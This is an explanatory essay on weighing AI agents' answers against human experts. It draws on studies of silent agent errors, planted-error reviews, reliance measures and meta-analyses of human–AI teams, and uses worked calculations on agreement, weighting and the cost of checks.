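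Agents do worse when they have to plan a new analysis. *Fail Loudly* (2026) tested agents on 1,054 data analysis tasks from three benchmarks. DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own work, delivered 970 answers, of which 405 (42%) were silent errors. RADAR, a system that adds checks while the analysis runs and makes the agent revise when one fails, delivered more answers (1,030), and fewer of them were silent errors (289, or 28%).

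Agents can also check models that other people have built. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model examined 24 clinical models with one planted flaw each. It could only send them invented patients and look at the predictions. In all three runs, it found the flaws in 23 models and missed the same one, a condition that lowered the predicted risk of death when it should have raised it slightly. An ordinary program written for the same audit found all 24 flaws, but it needed a list of established risk factors to detect the kind the language model missed.

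The same method could reveal how the attrition model makes its predictions. A reviewer could enter two imaginary employees who are identical except that one has 4.9 meeting hours a week and the other 5.1. If the prediction changes from "left" to "stayed", and changing any other input has no effect, the reviewer has found the agent's rule.

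## How much weight to give an agent against an expert

When an expert doubts an agent's answer, someone has to decide which of them to believe. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) recorded both the doubts and the decisions of people reviewing AI output that contained planted errors. The paper's system, also called EduPanel, uses three AI agents, all running Gemini 3 Flash, to rate teaching videos. One agent watches the video and lists its content and possible mistakes, another uses that list to score accuracy and coverage, and the third plays the intended student and scores everything else.

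Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each one, and could revise their own scores. Before showing these scores, the researchers had changed some of them by at least two points, and 26 of these planted errors were clear enough to analyse. The experts knew the system could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

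The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of EduPanel's correct scores. They disagreed more often with larger errors, from 29% of those two points off to 55% of those four points off.

The experts' revisions hardly reflected these doubts. They revised their own score in 21% of cases when shown a planted error and in 17% when shown a correct score. The similar rates are less worrying than they look, because an expert whose own score was right should keep it when the AI's score is wrong. Only 17% of the revisions made when shown planted errors moved towards the false score and away from the right one. But a manager who sees only the final scores learns little about which AI outputs the experts doubted.

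EduPanel may also have helped the experts. Where its scores were unaltered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw those scores. Some of this gain could come from practice, since nobody rescored the videos without AI. The errors were also measured against one researcher's verdicts, which took the AI's comments into account. Measured against the experts' own blind scores, the gain shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.10 points. EduPanel also flagged a biology video for placing DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division, an error all 12 experts had missed.

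### What such a review achieves

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, 10% of them wrong, and a reviewer catches errors and raises false alarms at the same rates as these experts.

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 44 | 56 |
| Right outputs | 90 | 810 |
| Share that is wrong | 33% | 6.5% |

The review modestly lowers the error rate among accepted outputs, from 10% to 6.5%. But most flagged outputs are right. If the outputs were yes-or-no answers, reversing every flagged one would correct 44 and make 90 wrong. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate an output, but it isn't enough on its own to overrule the agent.

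A flag is even weaker evidence of an error when errors are rare. If only 1% of outputs were wrong, about 4% of the flagged ones would be wrong. The planted errors were also fairly large, so reviewers would probably catch fewer of the small mistakes that a real system makes.

### When an agent and an expert disagree

A reviewer who has an independent answer can do more than flag possible errors. Suppose an agent answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an expert answers 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. The table shows the expected results for 100 questions.

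| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent right** | 72 | 18 |
| **Agent wrong** | 8 | 2 |

If the agent and the expert are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, they give the same answer. They therefore agree on 74 questions, and their shared answer is right on 72 of them (97%). They disagree on the other 26, and the agent is right on 18 of those (69%).

The same result comes from dividing the agent's odds of being right by the expert's:

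odds that the agent is right in a disagreement = (0.9 ÷ 0.1) ÷ (0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 2.25

Always siding with the agent gives 90 right answers, the same as not asking the expert. The expert helps by identifying 26 answers that deserve more attention. If another independent expert, also right 80% of the time, settled those 26, the total would rise to about 93 (72 + 0.8 × 26).

Agreement between an agent and an expert is stronger evidence that they are right when a question has many possible answers, such as a count, because two independent mistakes rarely produce the same number. But if the agent and the expert disagree on such a question, both may be wrong.

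### How shared errors weaken agreement

The 97% assumes that the agent and the expert make errors independently. They may not, because the expert may work from the same incomplete file as the agent, use the same model to prepare an answer, or read the agent's answer first. The next table keeps the agent's accuracy at 90% and the expert's at 80% but changes how often both are wrong together.

| Questions both get wrong | Shared answer is right | Agent is right when they disagree |
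|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 (independent) | 97% | 69% |
| 6 in 100 | 93% | 78% |
| 10 in 100 (expert wrong whenever the agent is) | 89% | 100% |

In the last row, the expert misses every one of the agent's errors, so the expert's agreement is useless as a check. Disagreement doesn't help either, because the expert is wrong whenever the two disagree.

People and AI often make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either kind alone, because their errors partly cancelled out. AI can also help settle disagreements between people. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* simulated this with pairs of clinicians who had rated patients' symptoms from videos.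 The clinicians disagreed on 35.5% of ratings. Letting GPT-5.1 settle these cases was 11 to 27 percentage points more accurate, depending on the video, than choosing one of the two clinicians at random.

To keep errors as independent as possible, the expert should write down an answer before seeing the agent's, and preferably use a different source.

### Why accuracy has to come from similar tasks

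An agent with an overall accuracy of 90% can be much less accurate on some tasks than on others. Suppose 80 of the 100 questions are simple lookups, which the agent gets right 97.5% of the time, and the other 20 require joining tables, which it gets right 60% of the time. If the expert is right 80% of the time on both kinds, the agent is right in 91% of disagreements about lookups but 27% of those about joins. A user who applied the overall figure of 69% for all disagreements to a join would trust the agent when the expert is more likely to be right.

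The estimate also needs to be based on enough tasks. If an agent gets 18 of 20 test questions right, its true accuracy could be from about 68% to 99%. At 68%, it would be right in about a third of its disagreements with this expert. The agent's stated confidence can't replace such a test, because it is often a poor guide to which answers are right.

### Combining numerical estimates

With numbers, a user can take a weighted average instead of choosing a side. The best weights depend on how large each one's errors usually are and whether they tend to go in the same direction:

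weight on the agent = (Ve − C) ÷ (Va + Ve − 2C)

Here Va and Ve are the *error variances* of the agent and the expert, which are their average squared errors if neither tends to guess too high or too low. C is the *covariance*, the average product of their errors, which is positive when both tend to err in the same direction. If the agent's weight is *w* and the expert's is 1 − *w*, the combined estimate has an error variance of *w*²Va + (1 − *w*)²Ve + 2*w*(1 − *w*)C, and the formula gives the *w* that minimizes this variance.

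Suppose an agent estimates that a project will take 120 days and an expert estimates 150. On similar projects, the agent's typical error was 10 days and the expert's 20, so Va is 100 and Ve is 400. If their errors are independent, C is 0 and the agent's weight is 400 ÷ 500, or 0.8.

| Covariance | Weight on the agent | Combined estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 126 days | 8.9 days |
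| 50 | 0.875 | 124 days | 9.7 days |
| 100 | 1.00 | 120 days | 10.0 days |

Including the expert's estimate helps when the errors are independent, even though the expert's errors are twice as large. The benefit disappears once the covariance reaches 100. Above that, the formula gives the expert a negative weight. Covariance is hard to estimate from a few projects, so it is safer to use the agent's estimate alone than to apply a negative weight.

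Averaging works for ordinary imprecision but not for the silent errors described in earlier sections. If an agent reports sales of 700 because a join counted an order three times, and the accounts show 300, a weight of 0.8 on the agent gives 620, which is still wrong. An unusually large gap between two estimates can warn of such an error. If their errors are independent, the two project estimates should typically differ by about 22 days (the square root of 100 + 400). A gap of 30 days is ordinary, but a gap of 100 suggests that one of them contains a mistake, and the user should look for it before averaging.

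### How researchers measure reliance

The formula gives the weight people should put on advice. To measure the weight they actually give it, researchers need to know what people thought before they saw the advice. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered on their own, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The table shows the main measures.

| Measure | What it counts | What to watch for |
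|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's | Includes answers the person would have given anyway |
| Switch fraction | Answers the person changed after seeing the advice | Mixes good and bad changes |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to the right answer, when the person began wrong and the AI was right | Ignores harmful switches |
| Relative self-reliance | Right answers kept, when the person began right and the AI was wrong | Ignores missed help |
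| Weight of advice | How far the person moved from their own estimate towards the AI's | Does not show whether moving was wise |

For example, if the expert moves from 150 days to 140 after seeing the agent's estimate of 120, the weight of advice is 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33. The best weight with independent errors was 0.8, so this expert relies too little on the agent.

The measures can classify the same behaviour differently. If a person and an AI both start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, the traditional definition counts this as over-reliance. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both exclude this case because the advice didn't change the person's answer. An over-reliance rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the person would have been wrong anyway.

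Of the 22 studies, 20 used people with no expertise in the task. Answering first may make people think harder than they would in ordinary use.

### How people weigh advice in practice

*Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) reports an experiment with real incentives in which participants tended to follow an AI's advice even when it contradicted the information in front of them or their own judgement. This harmed other people as well as themselves. The experiment predates current agents, so it is better evidence of people's tendency to over-rely on AI than of how often the advice is wrong today.

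Skilled people who get quick feedback seem to do much better. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI agents. The 16 available agents were built on older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The players faced two different decisions about trust.

In the rounds where any player could interrupt with an answer, each team decided whether to let an AI answer on its own or to mute it. Muting helped eight of the nine teams, and they gained 79% of the points they could have gained with perfect foresight. But 73% of the muting decisions came too late, often after the AI had lost the team points. Another 18% came too early, by about ten questions on average.

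In the other rounds, each team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Picking the better of the two AI suggestions every time would have scored 77.6%. Teams replaced a right answer of their own with a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of opportunities, and failed to adopt a right AI answer in 3.9%. The question writers had designed the questions so that people and AI would struggle with different ones, which probably made teamwork look more useful than it usually is.

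Agreement misled the players when their first answer was wrong and one of the two AIs gave the same wrong answer. In those cases, they failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time. An AI that shares the expert's mistake can do more harm than one that makes a different mistake.

The players also judged explanations by the wrong features. They tended to choose explanations that quoted the question or repeated its words, but those that showed an understanding of the question and had coherent reasoning were more likely to be right. Grounding in evidence was the only strong sign of a right answer that also influenced their choices.

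### Whether people and AI do better together

The quiz teams beat both their human and their AI members, but most human-AI combinations in experiments have not. The standard reference is the meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI than language models. It compares each combination with the human alone or the AI alone, whichever did better, so a combination can improve on the human and still fall short.

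On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the two (Hedges' *g* = −0.23) but clearly better than the human alone (*g* = 0.64). The result depended heavily on which of the two was stronger:

- When the human was better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46).
- When the AI was better than the human, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern. The AI was 73% accurate at both.

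| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. This fits the earlier example, in which the expert has to choose the right side in more than 69% of disagreements to improve on an agent that is right 90% of the time. Choosing at random would lower accuracy to 85%.

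The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and summarise 420 papers. Combinations of humans and AI again did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few studies tested the AI alone. The agents may also have made mistakes when extracting data, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Still, the similar result from an almost entirely new set of studies makes it less likely that the 2024 finding was specific to older technology.

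Poor experimental design could explain part of the loss. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found only 10 in which participants were told whether their answers were right. Without this feedback, people can't learn when to trust the AI. Among studies in which the AI explained its advice, those without feedback found that human–AI combinations did worse than the better of the human or AI alone (*g* = −0.31), while those with feedback found that combinations possibly did better (*g* = 0.30, with an interval that includes zero). No study randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the studies might explain the results.

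How people receive advice may matter too. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI. Working with GPT-4o raised their accuracy by about 24 percentage points, and the pairs did better than GPT-4o alone. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself. In a separate dataset, people received fixed advice that they could not ask about, and they did worse than people working alone on every question the AI got wrong. The two datasets used different tasks and AI systems, so conversation may not fully explain the difference. Still, asking an agent to defend a doubtful figure seems more promising than simply accepting or rejecting it.

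### When to defer to the agent

If an agent is measurably better than the available experts on similar tasks, there is a good case for accepting its answer by default. Giving a weaker expert the final say has on average made results worse, and it takes up the expert's time.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided group. Many physicians evidently did not use information the model could have provided. A later experiment, reported in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, was less clear. Physicians with AI help did not differ significantly from the AI alone, and the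 uncertainty was wide enough that either could have been considerably better.

An expert can still contribute when the user defers to the agent. In the 2026 meta-analysis, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. For example, an expert could define which samples count as human liver and leave the counting to the agent. The case for deferring holds only until the model, its tools or the kind of question changes.

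### When to prefer the expert

If nobody has measured the agent's accuracy on similar tasks, users can't calculate how much weight to give it, and an expert with a good record on such tasks is the safer choice. Experts can also ask what an ambiguous question means and may recognise an implausible total. An agent with a hidden fault may repeat the same error in thousands of answers, whereas an expert's slip usually affects only one.

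This argument is weaker if nobody has measured the expert's accuracy either. In the EduPanel study, the experts' blind scores agreed only moderately with each other, and the system's scores were about as close to the experts' consensus as the median expert's were. A job title doesn't establish how accurate someone is, so when neither the agent nor the expert has a track record, the best option is to test both.

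Such a test can take less work than it sounds. When an agent and an expert give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, they are either both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements show which is more accurate. With 100 questions and the accuracies used earlier, they would disagree on about 26, and someone would have to establish the correct answers only to those. The agent would be right on about 18 and the expert on 8. If they were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so 100 questions are not quite enough. With 200 questions and the same proportions, the chance falls below 1%. Measuring how often either is wrong also requires checking some of the answers on which they agree.

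### When a check is worth its cost

Whichever of them the user trusts, some answers deserve a further check. A check pays when

chance of an error × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose a wrong answer costs $1,000 if nobody catches it, and a review costs $30 and catches 44% of errors. If 10% of answers are wrong, a review saves $44 on average (0.10 × 0.44 × $1,000), which is more than it costs. If 5% are wrong, it saves only $22, which is less than it costs. The break-even error rate is 6.8%. If the reviewer also flags 10% of right answers and each false alarm costs $50 to resolve, then at a 10% error rate false alarms add $4.50 per answer. The total cost is then $34.50, still less than the $44 saved.

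The chance of catching an error depends on the check as well as the person. Someone who reads only the agent's final report may have almost no chance of noticing an ignored filter, so that review can waste money even when a mistake would be very expensive. A row count that costs $1 and catches one error in ten would save $10 per answer at the same 10% error rate. Even a check that catches the error may prevent little of the loss if it happens after the agent has sent a payment.

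Disagreement between the agent and the expert helps the user decide which answers to pay to have checked. In the example with independent errors, the agent is wrong in 31% of disagreements, but only 3% of the answers it shares with the expert are wrong. Suppose an error costs $1,000, and a thorough check costs $100 and catches 90% of errors. Checking would save about $277 per disagreement but only $24 per shared answer, so only the disagreements are worth checking. If the two were wrong together on 6 questions in 100, checking a shared answer would save about $66, which is still less than the check costs. At that rate, checking shared answers would be worthwhile if an error cost $2,000.

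People don't seem to check in this way. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six questions with a chatbot's answer to each, half of them wrong. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Of the 199 people, 82 visited ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 on none. People who trusted chatbots checked less, but whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to how much people checked. A habit of always or never checking puts too much effort into safe answers or too little into risky ones.

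An organisation can replace such habits with a rule for each kind of task, such as checking every disagreement and every payment above a certain amount. It should also check a few of the remaining answers at random to keep its estimate of the error rate up to date.
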